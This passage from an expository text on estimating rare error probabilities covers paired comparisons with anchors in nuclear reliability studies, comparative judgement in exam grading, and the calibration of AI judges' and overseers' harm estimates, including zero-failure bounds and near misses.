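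1. Each expert sees every pair of tasks and says which is likelier to go wrong. "Equally likely" is not allowed.
2. The analyst works out what share of the experts chose each task in each pair. In the example, 19 of the 20 chose task 6 over task 1, or 95%.
3. The analyst converts each share into a normal deviate, the point on the standard normal curve with that share of the area below it. A share of 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.65.
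4. Each task's scale value is the average of its deviates, counting the comparison of the task with itself as 0.

| Task 6 compared with | Share choosing task 6 | Normal deviate |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 95% | 1.65 |
| Task 2 | 80% | 0.84 |
| Task 3 | 85% | 1.04 |
| Task 4 | 90% | 1.28 |
| Task 5 | 60% | 0.25 |
| Itself | | 0 |

The deviates add up to 5.06, and dividing by six gives task 6 a scale value of 0.84. Task 1, the least likely to go wrong, gets −0.64. These values show the order of the tasks and the spacing between them, but they are not probabilities.

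As with reward models' scores, the spacing comes entirely from how often people disagree. If all the experts make the same choice, the deviate is infinite, so the analyst must substitute a share just short of 100%. With 19 experts, that share is 97.5% and the deviate is 1.96, whether the experts think one error is ten times as likely as the other or ten thousand times. Comer and colleagues warn that an error with a probability of 0.6, placed among errors with probabilities near 0.01, would probably be judged more likely in every comparison and end up with a fairly arbitrary estimate. They advise analysts to compare only tasks of the same type and with broadly similar probabilities, which requires a rough idea of the probabilities before starting.

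### Fixing the scale with anchors

To turn scale values into probabilities, the analyst needs anchors, which here are tasks whose error probabilities are already known or estimated. The method assumes that

log₁₀(p) = a·s + b,

where p is the probability of an error and s is its scale value. Two anchors are enough to find a and b.

Suppose one anchor has a scale value of 1 and a probability of 0.01, and another has a scale value of −1 and a probability of 0.001. Since log₁₀(0.01) = −2 and log₁₀(0.001) = −3,

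−2 = a + b and −3 = −a + b,

so a = 0.5 and b = −2.5. A task with a scale value of 0.2 has log₁₀(p) = −2.4, which makes its probability about 0.004.

Suppose the first anchor's probability should have been 0.1. Then a = 1 and b = −2, and every estimate changes except the second anchor's.

| Scale value | Probability, first anchor at 0.01 | Probability, first anchor at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 10 |
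| 1 (first anchor) | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| −1 (second anchor) | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| −3 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |

The estimated probability of an error on the task between the anchors rises fourfold, less than the tenfold correction to the anchor. Beyond the anchors, the estimate for the rarest error falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, although the analyst has learned only that a different, much more common error happens more often than expected. At the other end of the scale, the formula gives a probability of 10, which is impossible.

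The correction tilts the line around the second anchor, so its effect grows with distance from that anchor. Estimating rare disasters with this method usually means extrapolating, because known error rates are mostly for common errors. An AI company could measure how often a chatbot gets a date wrong and use that rate as an anchor, but the harms it most needs to estimate would be far down the scale, where a small mistake in the slope distorts the estimate most.

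Comer and colleagues recommend using four anchors when possible, spread evenly along the scale and including the tasks at both ends. The analyst then fits the line to the anchors by regression, so no single anchor determines it.

### Nineteen instructors and 35 tasks

The NRC's test, which Comer and colleagues report, compared this method with simply asking experts for probabilities. The 19 experts were certified instructors for boiling water reactors and averaged 11 years' experience as instructors or operators. The researchers thought instructors would judge errors better than operators, psychologists or risk analysts would, because instructors had seen many crews handle simulated accidents.

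The instructors judged two sets of tasks. One set had 15 tasks involving whole systems during an emergency, such as failing to release the reactor's pressure by hand within 10 minutes. The other had 20 simple slips, such as reading the wrong meter. The instructors compared every pair within each set, making 105 choices for the first and 190 for the second. They then directly estimated a probability for each task, on a scale from certainty down to 1 in 10 million, and gave a range that they were 90% sure contained it. The comparisons came first because someone who had just written down 35 probabilities might simply have compared those numbers. The schedule allowed about 90 minutes for the comparisons and 30 for the direct estimates.

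Before using an expert's comparisons, the researchers checked whether they were consistent. If someone says that A is likelier than B, B is likelier than C, and C is likelier than A, no ranking can fit all three answers. The coefficient of consistency counts these circles:

k = 1 − (number of circles ÷ largest possible number).

With 15 tasks there can be at most 140 circles. The instructors' average k was 0.886, or an average of about 16 circles. The least consistent instructor had a k of 0.671, or about 46 circles. Someone choosing at random would average about 0.19. For the 20 simple slips, the instructors' average k was 0.863. The instructors had a stable order in mind, but k does not measure whether that order was right.

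A second check used Kendall's coefficient of concordance to measure how closely the instructors agreed. The coefficient uses only the order in which each instructor ranked the tasks, and it runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings.

| | From comparisons | From direct estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 15 emergency tasks | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| 20 simple slips | 0.57 | 0.42 |

For the emergency tasks, these figures imply that the average correlation between two instructors' rankings was about 0.52 when they compared tasks and 0.36 when they gave direct estimates. This is evidence that people rank better when they compare, but part of the advantage may come from repetition. Each emergency task's place in an instructor's ranking depended on 14 choices with comparisons and on a single number with direct estimates, so a careless answer would distort the ranking from direct estimates more.

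Individual direct estimates varied widely. When instructors were asked how likely an operator is to miss the step of starting a backup shutdown system after the control rods have failed to go in, one answered 1 in 10 million and another 1 in 5. To combine the answers to each question, the researchers dropped any more than two standard deviations from the average on a logarithmic scale, then took the geometric mean of the odds, p / (1 − p). That gave about 1 in 10,000 for this error.

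The combined direct estimates closely matched the probabilities from comparisons. On a logarithmic scale, the two correlated at 0.94 for the emergency tasks and 0.89 for the simple slips. They differed by as much as a factor of ten for only one of the 15 emergency tasks. In that task, outside power and the plant's own diesel generators have both failed, and the operator's error is trying to restore outside power before starting the generators. The direct estimate was 0.01, and the comparisons gave 0.001.

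### One order, six sets of probabilities

For the emergency tasks, the only anchors were the instructors' own direct estimates. For the simple slips, the researchers could also use anchors from Swain and Guttmann's handbook and from experiments on training simulators. They tried two anchors and then four from each source, which gave six sets of probabilities from the same comparisons. The table shows the least and most likely of the 20 slips.

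| Source of anchors | Number of anchors | Effect on probability of one step up the scale | Ignoring all of five alarms | Missing the last of ten alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimates | 2 | × 63 | 0.000002 | 0.04 |
| Direct estimates | 4 | × 44 | 0.000006 | 0.06 |
| Handbook | 2 | × 25 | 0.0001 | 0.25 |
| Handbook | 4 | × 14 | 0.00006 | 0.04 |
| Simulator | 2 | × 7.8 | 0.0002 | 0.03 |
| Simulator | 4 | × 2.2 | 0.0008 | 0.005 |

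The 20 tasks are in the same order in every row, because the anchors change only the line that converts scale values into probabilities. But in the first row, missing the last alarm is over 20,000 times as likely as ignoring all five, while in the last row it is less than seven times as likely. The comparisons alone give no reason to prefer one row to another.

With only two anchors, an extreme one could distort the whole set. The two alarm tasks were the anchors in the first and third rows. The instructors had put the chance of ignoring all five alarms at only 2 in a million, which pulled the other estimates down. The handbook put the chance of missing the last of ten alarms at 1 in 4, which pushed the others up. Comer and colleagues compared the results with the ranges the instructors had given for each task. With two direct estimates as anchors, 6 of the 20 probabilities fell below the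 range. With two handbook anchors, 7 were above it and 1 was below. Using four anchors cut the number outside the range to 3 in both cases.

More anchors didn't help with the simulator data. The estimates bunched together with four simulator anchors, and the researchers thought this was probably because the anchors' probabilities covered only a narrow range. That can't be the whole explanation, because the estimates were far less bunched with just two of those anchors, which covered the same range. The researchers' fitted lines imply roughly the simulator rates shown here.

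| Error | Simulator | Direct estimate | Comparisons with four handbook anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the wrong switch, with only labels to tell them apart | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| Choosing the wrong switch, with switches grouped by function | 0.0006 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Choosing the wrong switch, with lines on the panel showing the layout | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |
| Turning a rotary control the wrong way | 0.006 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

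The instructors' judgments matched the simulator data on which of the three switch errors were more likely, but not on the rotary control. On the simulator, turning the rotary control the wrong way was almost as common as the most common switch error, but the instructors' comparisons placed it well below two of the switch errors. No straight line can fit both orders, so the regression produced a nearly flat one, in which scale values hardly affect the probability. The resulting estimates for all 20 slips covered a narrower range than the four anchors did.

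A flat line can therefore be a sign that the anchors and the comparisons conflict, but it doesn't show which is wrong. The instructors may have underrated the error, or the simulator exercises may not have matched the task the instructors had in mind.

Nine of the 20 tasks also fell outside the range of the simulator anchors, either above the highest or below the lowest. The task furthest below was ignoring all five alarms. With four simulator anchors, the 95% confidence limits for its probability ran from 0.000007 to 0.08, a factor of more than 11,000. For some tasks near the middle of the scale, the limits differed by a factor of only 20.

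### Why the direct estimates held up

The researchers write in their summary that direct estimation seemed preferable for both ease of use and quality of results, but they conclude more cautiously that the analyses alone aren't enough to choose between the methods. Direct estimation is clearly more practical. It needs perhaps six experts instead of 10 to 12, and it can easily produce a range as well as a single figure. The number of direct estimates also grows only in proportion to the number of tasks, whereas n tasks require n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. Doubling the number of tasks from 20 to 40 would raise the number of comparisons from 190 to 780.

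Direct estimates did well even though individual instructors' answers differed by factors of a million, partly because every instructor judged every task. If one instructor's figures are always ten times another's, the difference shifts all the averages equally and doesn't change their order. The mock juries and the surgeons lacked this protection because different people mostly judged different cases. Much of the benefit of comparing can therefore come from having the same people judge everything and averaging their answers on a logarithmic scale.

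Nearly 300 comparisons from each instructor produced much the same probabilities as 35 direct estimates, and only with anchors from another source. This counts against having overseers always compare and never estimate. The instructors had more faith in their comparisons, though. On a scale from 1 (strongly agree that their judgments were accurate) to 6 (strongly disagree), they averaged 2.1 for comparisons and 3.1 for direct estimates. They found the two almost equally difficult.

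But the test did not compare the methods fairly. They agreed most closely when the anchors were the instructors' own direct estimates. If those estimates were all ten times too high, the probabilities from comparisons would also be ten times too high, and the two methods would agree just as closely. The researchers also had no true error rates for the 35 tasks. The direct estimates correlated better with the handbook's figures (0.68 against 0.57), but many of those figures were also expert judgments.

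The simulator came closest to providing an outside check. The direct estimates were within about a factor of three of the simulator rates for the three switch errors, but less than a tenth of the simulator rate for the rotary control. The simulator covered only these four tasks, too few to show that either method is accurate. The researchers called the inability to test predictions against actual errors the main drawback of using expert judgment.

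The test also gives little support to the assumption that probabilities rise by a constant factor with each step up the scale. Scale values for the simple slips correlated better with the logarithms of the direct estimates (0.89) than with the estimates themselves (0.67), and the same was true of the handbook's figures (0.57 against 0.23). But all these figures come wholly or partly from people's judgments, and people may judge likelihood on a logarithmic scale even if the real error rates don't follow one.

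### Ratios and contributing factors

In another method, experts judge how many times more likely one error is than another. Analysts link these judgments in a chain, so they need only one known probability to estimate the others. Suppose one error has a known probability of 0.001. If experts judge a second error to be three times as likely, a third twice as likely as the second, and a fourth five times as likely as the third, the estimates are 0.003, 0.006 and 0.03.

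A wrong anchor has a simpler effect here, because it multiplies every estimate by the same factor and leaves the ratios unchanged. The method's weakness is that errors in the ratios multiply along the chain, as they do in SaferAI's attack models. Nuclear instructors judging familiar tasks would probably estimate ratios better than the students who compared causes of death, but the 1984 test didn't include this method, so it offers no evidence either way.

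SLIM, the Success Likelihood Index Method, asks experts why an error might happen. David Embrey and colleagues set out a computer-aided version in 1984 in a report for Brookhaven National Laboratory. Experts choose the factors that affect performance, such as time pressure, training and the quality of written procedures. They give each factor a weight and rate how favourable it is for each task. The index is the weighted sum:

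index = Σ (weight × rating).

Suppose time pressure has a weight of 0.5, procedures 0.3 and training 0.2, and a task's ratings on them are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9, where 1 is ideal. The index is 0.20 + 0.24 + 0.18 = 0.62. In a common version of the method, the analyst then uses the index in place of the scale value in the earlier formula. If one anchor has an index of 0.4 and a probability of 0.1, and another has an index of 0.9 and a probability of 0.001, the task's error probability is about 0.013. If the plant gave operators more time, raising the first rating to 0.8, the probability would fall to about 0.002.

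An engineer can use SLIM to see which improvement would help most, which a list of paired comparisons doesn't show. But the conversion to probabilities still depends on anchors, so SLIM has the same trouble with wrong anchors and with tasks outside their range. In 1983, Seaver and Stillwell couldn't yet recommend a method of this type, because researchers had rarely used one to estimate probabilities and had done little to test its accuracy.

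Researchers have since used simulators to test methods of predicting human error, but simulators are better for checking which tasks are harder than for measuring small probabilities. The International HRA Empirical Study, which began in the 2000s, compared analysts' predictions with the performance of 14 crews in a simulator at Halden, Norway. If none of 14 crews makes a particular error, its true rate could still be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000 at the same confidence level, researchers would need about 3,000 attempts without an error.

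## Exam papers and AI judges: fitting scores to known reference points

The nuclear instructors could rank errors, but few of those errors had a known rate to use as a reference point. Exam boards have more reference points, because every script from last year's exam already has a mark and a grade. Some boards have tried asking examiners to compare two scripts and say which is better, instead of marking them. If examiners compare last year's scripts with this year's, the board can use their choices to find the mark on the new paper that is equivalent to last year's pass mark.

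Exam boards need to fit scores to known reference points because papers vary in difficulty. A pass mark of 50 on one paper may equal 46 on a harder one. According to *GCSE and A level grading*, a British government guide, boards first use data to find possible grade boundaries that reflect how hard students found the paper. Senior examiners then compare work at those marks with work at last year's boundaries.

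### From last year's pass mark to this year's

The older comparative method fits a Bradley–Terry model to many pairwise choices, which puts scripts from both years on one quality scale. If last year's scripts at the pass mark of 50 have a quality of 0.4, and this year's scripts reach 0.4 at 46 marks, the new pass mark is 46. Each script probably needs at least ten comparisons.

Benton, Cunningham and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the simplified pairs method of standard maintaining to statistical equating*, describe a shorter method that can use each script just once:

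1. Examiners see pairs of scripts, one from each paper, with the marks hidden. They choose the better one, allowing for how hard the questions were.
2. For each pair, analysts calculate d, the new script's mark minus the old script's mark.
3. They fit a logistic regression, P(new script chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bd)).
4. They find the difference at which examiners are equally likely to choose either script, which is d = −a/b, and add it to last year's pass mark.

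In a sociology exam marked out of 75, a comparison of 289 pairs gave a difference of −2.6 marks, so the new paper was harder. The unit is marks because the scripts had already been marked, whereas the gap between two reward scores has no fixed unit. If examiners became less consistent, a and b would shrink together, so −a/b would stay about the same but be less certain.

The researchers tested the method on two English literature questions whose difference in difficulty they knew. The 145 pupils who had answered both averaged 65.2% on an essay about a Priestley play and 55.9% on one about an Orwell novel, so the Orwell question was 9.3 percentage points harder. Six experienced markers, who had not been told this, judged 50 pairs each. The difference estimated from their choices was 11.9 points, with a 95% interval from 6.8 to 17.0. All six chose the Orwell script more often than not. The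 slowest marker typically took 8.6 minutes per pair and the fastest 1.5, but speed had no clear link with accuracy.

Benton, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *A summary of OCR's pilots of the use of Comparative Judgement*, report 13 trials at an English exam board. The grade boundaries suggested by comparative judgement ranged from 8% of the available marks below the real ones to 8% above, averaging 1% below. Each exercise took about 30 hours of examiners' time. The board also used the method to help set boundaries for seven papers in autumn 2020, when the pandemic had left it without the usual statistics.

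### Allowing for a harder paper

Examiners only say which script is better, but to do this they have to decide how much credit to give for harder questions, and they may get this wrong. *Maintaining standards in summer 2019*, from the exam regulator Ofqual, notes that similar performance tends to look better on an easier paper. Benton and Bramley, in *Maintaining standards*, discuss older research in which examiners set boundaries directly. That research suggests examiners had a good sense of which way a boundary should move but didn't move it far enough.

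*Evaluating accuracy and bias of different comparative judgment equating methods* (2025), also from Ofqual, checked 17 comparison exercises against a statistical link between papers. The comparisons were off by less than 1 mark out of 25 on average in English, and by 1 to 2 marks out of 50 in maths. But assuming no difference in difficulty would have worked about as well, because the English papers were equally hard and the maths papers differed by at most about 2 marks.

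When the maths papers differed in difficulty by more than 1.5 marks, examiners usually made too little allowance for the difference. When the new paper was easier, their choices implied on average that it was harder. There were few such cases, and the examiners in the literature trial had coped with a much larger difference. Still, an overseer comparing two AI models could avoid the problem by giving both the same prompts, whereas an exam board can't give the same paper to pupils from different years.

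### Pairing that inflates reliability

Comparing an excellent script with a dreadful one is mostly a waste of time. Some platforms therefore use adaptive pairing, which matches scripts that have done about equally well so far. This gets more information from each choice, but it can also make the results look more reliable than they are. The usual measure is

reliability = (variance of scores − variance due to error) / variance of scores.

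Suppose 16 scripts are equally good and examiners choose at random. If winners always meet winners, one script is bound to win four times in a row, and its last opponent will have won three times in a row. The model rates that opponent as strong, so it gives the winner a very high score. With random pairing, a lucky script's opponents would mostly have mixed records, so four wins would count for less. Adaptive pairing therefore lets luck widen the spread of scores, and the formula counts the extra spread as real differences in quality. *The reliability of adaptive comparative judgment* reports simulations in which random data produced a reliability above 0.8.

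Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, found the same inflation with real English essays. Reliability was 0.97 with adaptive pairing but 0.82 when examiners compared every essay in a subset with every other. A separate study without adaptive pairing had a reliability of only 0.70, yet its scores correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks.

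An inflated reliability figure can do practical harm because assessors use it to decide when they have enough comparisons. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, report that one platform made its pairing less adaptive because of this concern and another stopped investigating adaptive pairing. They think a better statistical method could make adaptive pairing usable. In their simulations of 100 scripts with 20 comparisons each, four ways of restraining extreme scores all worked well with random pairing. Only one of the four worked with adaptive pairing, and most studies use a different one.

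### Three ways to correct the numbers

Someone who knows the outcomes of enough cases can correct a judge's probabilities directly. The hypothetical overseer overstated the risk of all thousand outputs, and three common corrections to those estimates give these results.

| Overseer said | Actual rate | After shifting the average | After logistic recalibration | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
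| 10% | 1% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 30% | 5% | 5.3% | 5.0% | 5% |
| 60% | 20% | 16.3% | 20.0% | 20% |

The table flatters all three, because it tests each correction on the same outputs that produced it.

Shifting the average adds the same constant, here −2.04, to every output's log odds. This assumes that the judge's odds are all wrong by the same factor. The method needs the least data because it estimates only one number, but its precision depends on the number of harmful cases rather than the total. With 37 harmful outputs, the correction is still uncertain by a factor of about 1.4 in either direction. Adding a constant doesn't change how the outputs rank by risk.

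Logistic recalibration also corrects the spread. It fits the same regression that gives the calibration slope b, then replaces each stated probability with the regression's prediction. Machine-learning researchers call this Platt scaling, after John Platt, who described a version in 1999 that starts from a model's raw scores. The method assumes a linear relationship between the stated and actual log odds. Here the intercept is −1.89 and b is 1.23, but the 95% interval for b runs from about 0.90 to 1.57. Because that interval includes 1, even 1,000 outputs aren't enough to establish that the spread needs correcting. Van Calster and colleagues advise shifting the average first and refitting a whole model only if the new sample is fairly large. Logistic recalibration keeps the outputs in the same order as long as b is positive. If b were negative, the judge's higher scores would go with lower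 risk, and recalibration would reverse the order.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the true risk never falls as the judge's score rises, not that the relationship is a straight line. It merges neighbouring groups whose rates are in the wrong order, which produces the rising series of steps that best fits the outcomes. Suppose a smaller sample has 1 harmful output among 70 marked at 10%, none among 20 marked at 30%, and 2 among 10 marked at 60%. The first two groups are out of order, so the method merges them and gives both a risk of 1 in 90. It never reverses the judge's ranking of two outputs, but it can give them the same risk, as it does here.

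Isotonic regression estimates each step from only the cases in that step, so it generally needs much more data than fitting a line does. It can also give absurd estimates for rare harms. If none of the 700 outputs that the overseer rated at 10% had been harmful, isotonic regression would have estimated their risk at exactly zero.

All three methods also work with expert reviewers' labels instead of outcomes. The corrected figure is then the chance that a reviewer would call the output harmful. If reviewers miss four-fifths of dangerous doses, the figure for dangerous doses will be about five times too low.

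### The right scale and the wrong order

AI judges need a common scale too, since one may give most conversations 5 out of 10 while another gives them 8. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (September 2026), Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues fitted judges' scores to human ratings of one set of conversations, then applied the fit to another set.

The first set contains recordings of strangers who talked for at least 25 minutes and then answered questions about how the conversation had gone. The researchers chose 32 of these conversations as anchors. A new judge scores all 32, and a straight line then gives its scores the same average and spread as the human ratings:

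calibrated score = human average + (human spread / judge's spread) × (score − judge's average).

On a ten-point scale, the human ratings of the anchors average 7.85, with a standard deviation of 0.94. If a judge's scores average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, a score of 7 from that judge becomes 8.79.

The second set contains 200 conversations in which a caller booked or changed a flight with a human agent or one of four AI systems. The table shows how far apart the judges' score distributions were, measured as the average number of points one judge's scores would have to move to match another's.

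| What the judges scored | Before calibration | Matching average and spread | Line chosen to minimize the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success | 1.44 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| How human the agent sounded | 3.08 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Ability to do the task | 2.31 | 0.84 | 0.30 |

The judges' score distributions came roughly 3 to 10 times closer together, although the judges had never seen human ratings of the flight calls. This measures only how closely the judges resembled one another. The researchers had no human scores for the flight calls, only people's choices between pairs, and the judges predicted those choices badly.

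A rule that always prefers the shorter call agreed with people on 65.0% of pairs for ability to do the task and 60.4% for sounding human. None of the nine combinations of judge model and input format beat the rule on the task, and only one beat it on sounding human. People agreed with one another on 84% of pairs for the task and 87% for sounding human. Calibration with a rising line couldn't improve the judges' agreement with people, because it leaves every pair in its original order. One judge agreed with people about the task on only 38% of pairs, both before and after calibration.

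The fit also ignores which score belongs to which conversation, so a judge that gave scores at random could match the human average and spread perfectly. In the first set, the best judge's rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.32. If the ordinary correlation was similar, a conversation this judge scores one standard deviation above average should be only about a third of a standard deviation above the human average. The best estimate of its human rating would then be about 8.15, not the fitted score of 8.79. Matching distributions makes scores from different judges look alike, but it doesn't make a judge's high score as trustworthy as a high human rating.

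The two settings also differ in how length relates to quality. Among the clearest pairs of strangers' conversations, the better conversation had the longer transcript 83% of the time, whereas shorter flight calls were usually better. A judge that favored longer conversations would therefore usually rank the strangers' conversations correctly and the flight calls incorrectly.

Having the AI judges compare conversations directly did not help. On those clearest pairs, scoring each conversation separately identified the better one up to 94% of the time, while direct comparison did so at most 91% of the time. Two of the four models chose whichever conversation came first about 90% of the time. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking whether a judge's measurements stay consistent when its prompt contains typos or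 synonyms, before comparing the judge with people. The method separates a judge's leniency from its consistency, which would help a developer decide whether to rescale the judge or replace it.

### Scores built from comparisons

Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, rank answers first and put them on a scale afterwards. Their benchmark tests whether AI models can write like people in particular settings between 1831 and 1930. In earlier work, the team had found that readers could tell authentic passages from AI imitations when comparing them directly, but not necessarily when rating one alone. For 346 of the 866 questions, they therefore score answers by comparison:

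1. An AI judge compares every pair of reference answers to a question. These include authentic passages and several weaker answers. It judges each pair twice, with the order reversed.
2. A Bradley–Terry model gives each reference answer a strength, which then stays fixed.
3. The judge compares a new answer with all the references, which gives the new answer a strength too.
4. A logistic curve converts the gap between the new answer's strength and the average authentic strength into a score.

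To fit the curve, the researchers treat some authentic passages and weaker answers as new. They then set the curve's level so that an answer as strong as the average authentic passage scores 90%. Without that choice, the same answer would have scored between 33% and 65%.

One question asks how an American army engineer in 1861 would have explained the use of large smooth-bore guns. GPT-4o's answer has a published strength of −1.65 and a published score of 15.9%, which imply that the curve has a slope of about 0.86. The table shows the other scores estimated with that slope, and what they would be if the average authentic answer scored 65%.

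| Answer | Strength | Score, average authentic answer at 90% | Score, average authentic answer at 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic passage | 4.33 | 97% | 87% |
| Another authentic passage | 1.40 | 72% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5's imitation | 1.34 | 71% | 33% |
| GPT-4o's answer | −1.65 | 16% | 4% |
| Passage from an 1864 text on another subject | −3.12 | 5% | 1% |

The order is the same in both columns. The 16% is therefore a grade on a scale the researchers chose, not the frequency of any event. The distances between strengths can also be arbitrary. Authentic passages often win every comparison with the weaker answers, and the size of the gap then depends mainly on a statistical assumption, as it did when the nuclear instructors all agreed.

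To make differences between scores easier to interpret, the researchers asked six people to judge 90 pairs of answers. Two people agreed with each other on 66.7% of pairs, and people agreed with the automated ranking on 68.9%. The chance that a reader would prefer the higher-scoring model's answer started at 50% and rose 5 percentage points for each 10-point difference between the two models' scores, so a reader would prefer a model scoring 70% to one scoring 60% about 55% of the time.

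### When no harm has occurred

Recalibrating from outcomes requires some bad outcomes, but for the worst harms there may be none. If each of n independent trials has a chance p of causing harm, the chance of seeing no harm at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

After 300 clean trials, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in a million takes about three million clean trials. If one harm occurs in n trials, the upper bound on the risk rises to about 4.7/n, so the testers need about 4.7 million trials in total, with no second harm.

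Even these figures assume perfect detection. If overseers notice only a fifth of harmful outputs, they need five times as many clean trials, or about 15 million. The trials must also be independent. A company might run 100 rewordings of each of 30,000 prompts and count three million trials. But if all the rewordings of a prompt succeed or fail together, it has only 30,000 independent trials, which support a bound of 1 in 10,000. The prompts also have to resemble real use, since testing three million harmless requests for birthday messages can't show how often a model gives harmful medical advice.

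### Near misses and milder harms

One way round the shortage of disasters is to study near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't. The chance of harm is then

P(harm) = P(near miss) × P(harm, given a near miss).

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous dose in 1 of every 1,000 answers about medicines, but a separate filter blocks nearly all of these. To show that fewer than 1 in a million answers get through, testers need evidence that the filter misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous answers. That takes about 3,000 dangerous answers with no miss. The chatbot would have to give about three million answers to produce that many, so waiting for near misses takes as many answers as testing the chatbot and filter together.

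Testers can save effort by creating the near misses themselves, writing 3,000 dangerous answers and feeding them to the filter. A few thousand ordinary answers would then be enough to estimate roughly how often the chatbot errs. But the invented answers may be easier to catch than real ones. If the chatbot and the filter were trained on similar data, both may miss the same drug interaction, and the filter would let the dangerous answer through.

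Counts of near misses can also mislead. If overseers become more watchful, they will record more near misses even as the system gets safer, much as visitors to Chatbot Arena rejected more answers from models that hadn't changed.

Another substitute is to extrapolate from milder harms. Suppose a company records 100 incidents that each cost over $1,000, of which 10 cost over $10,000. If incidents become ten times rarer with every tenfold rise in cost, the company should expect 0.0001 incidents costing over $1 billion in an equally long period. But with so few costly incidents, the data also fit a sevenfold drop at each step, which would make billion-dollar incidents about 8.5 times as common. The nuclear analysts had the same trouble with tasks far beyond their anchors.

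Better data on small losses would narrow that range but wouldn't show that large losses have the same causes. A chatbot's mistakes about dates may not indicate whether it would help somebody build a weapon. Milder events are most useful when they are an earlier stage of the same accident, such as a dangerous dose that hasn't yet reached the filter.

### When the model changes

A correction fitted to one group of cases may not suit another. Van Calster and colleagues attribute this to differences between populations, changes over time and differences in measurement. The heart-disease model that the Austrian doctors tried came from hospitals where 31% of patients had the disease, while 44% of the Austrian patients did. Its estimates for the Austrian patients were too high, although the difference in rates would suggest they'd be too low. Adjusting only for the higher base rate would have raised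 them further.

A correction fitted to one AI model can fail on a new one even when its average prediction still looks accurate. Suppose the overseer's recalibrated figures of 1%, 5% and 20% were right for the old model. The new model causes just as much harm but writes more fluently, so the overseer gives a 10% risk to 10 of the 20 harmful outputs that would previously have got 60%. The average still looks fine, with about 35 harms predicted among the 1,000 outputs and 37 occurring. But the harm rate in the group that should be safest has risen from 1% to 2.4%, and the AUC has fallen from 0.81 to 0.65. Refitting the curve would correct the probabilities but leave the overseer no better at telling harmful outputs from harmless ones.

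Labelling a fresh sample of the new model's outputs would reveal this change, because the harms are fairly common. To show that a harm is rarer than 1 in a million, the company would need another three million clean trials for each new model. At one minute per output, reading these would take one person about 25 years of full-time work. The company could count some of the old model's trials if it could show that both models fail in the same ways, but it has no failures to compare for a harm that neither has caused.
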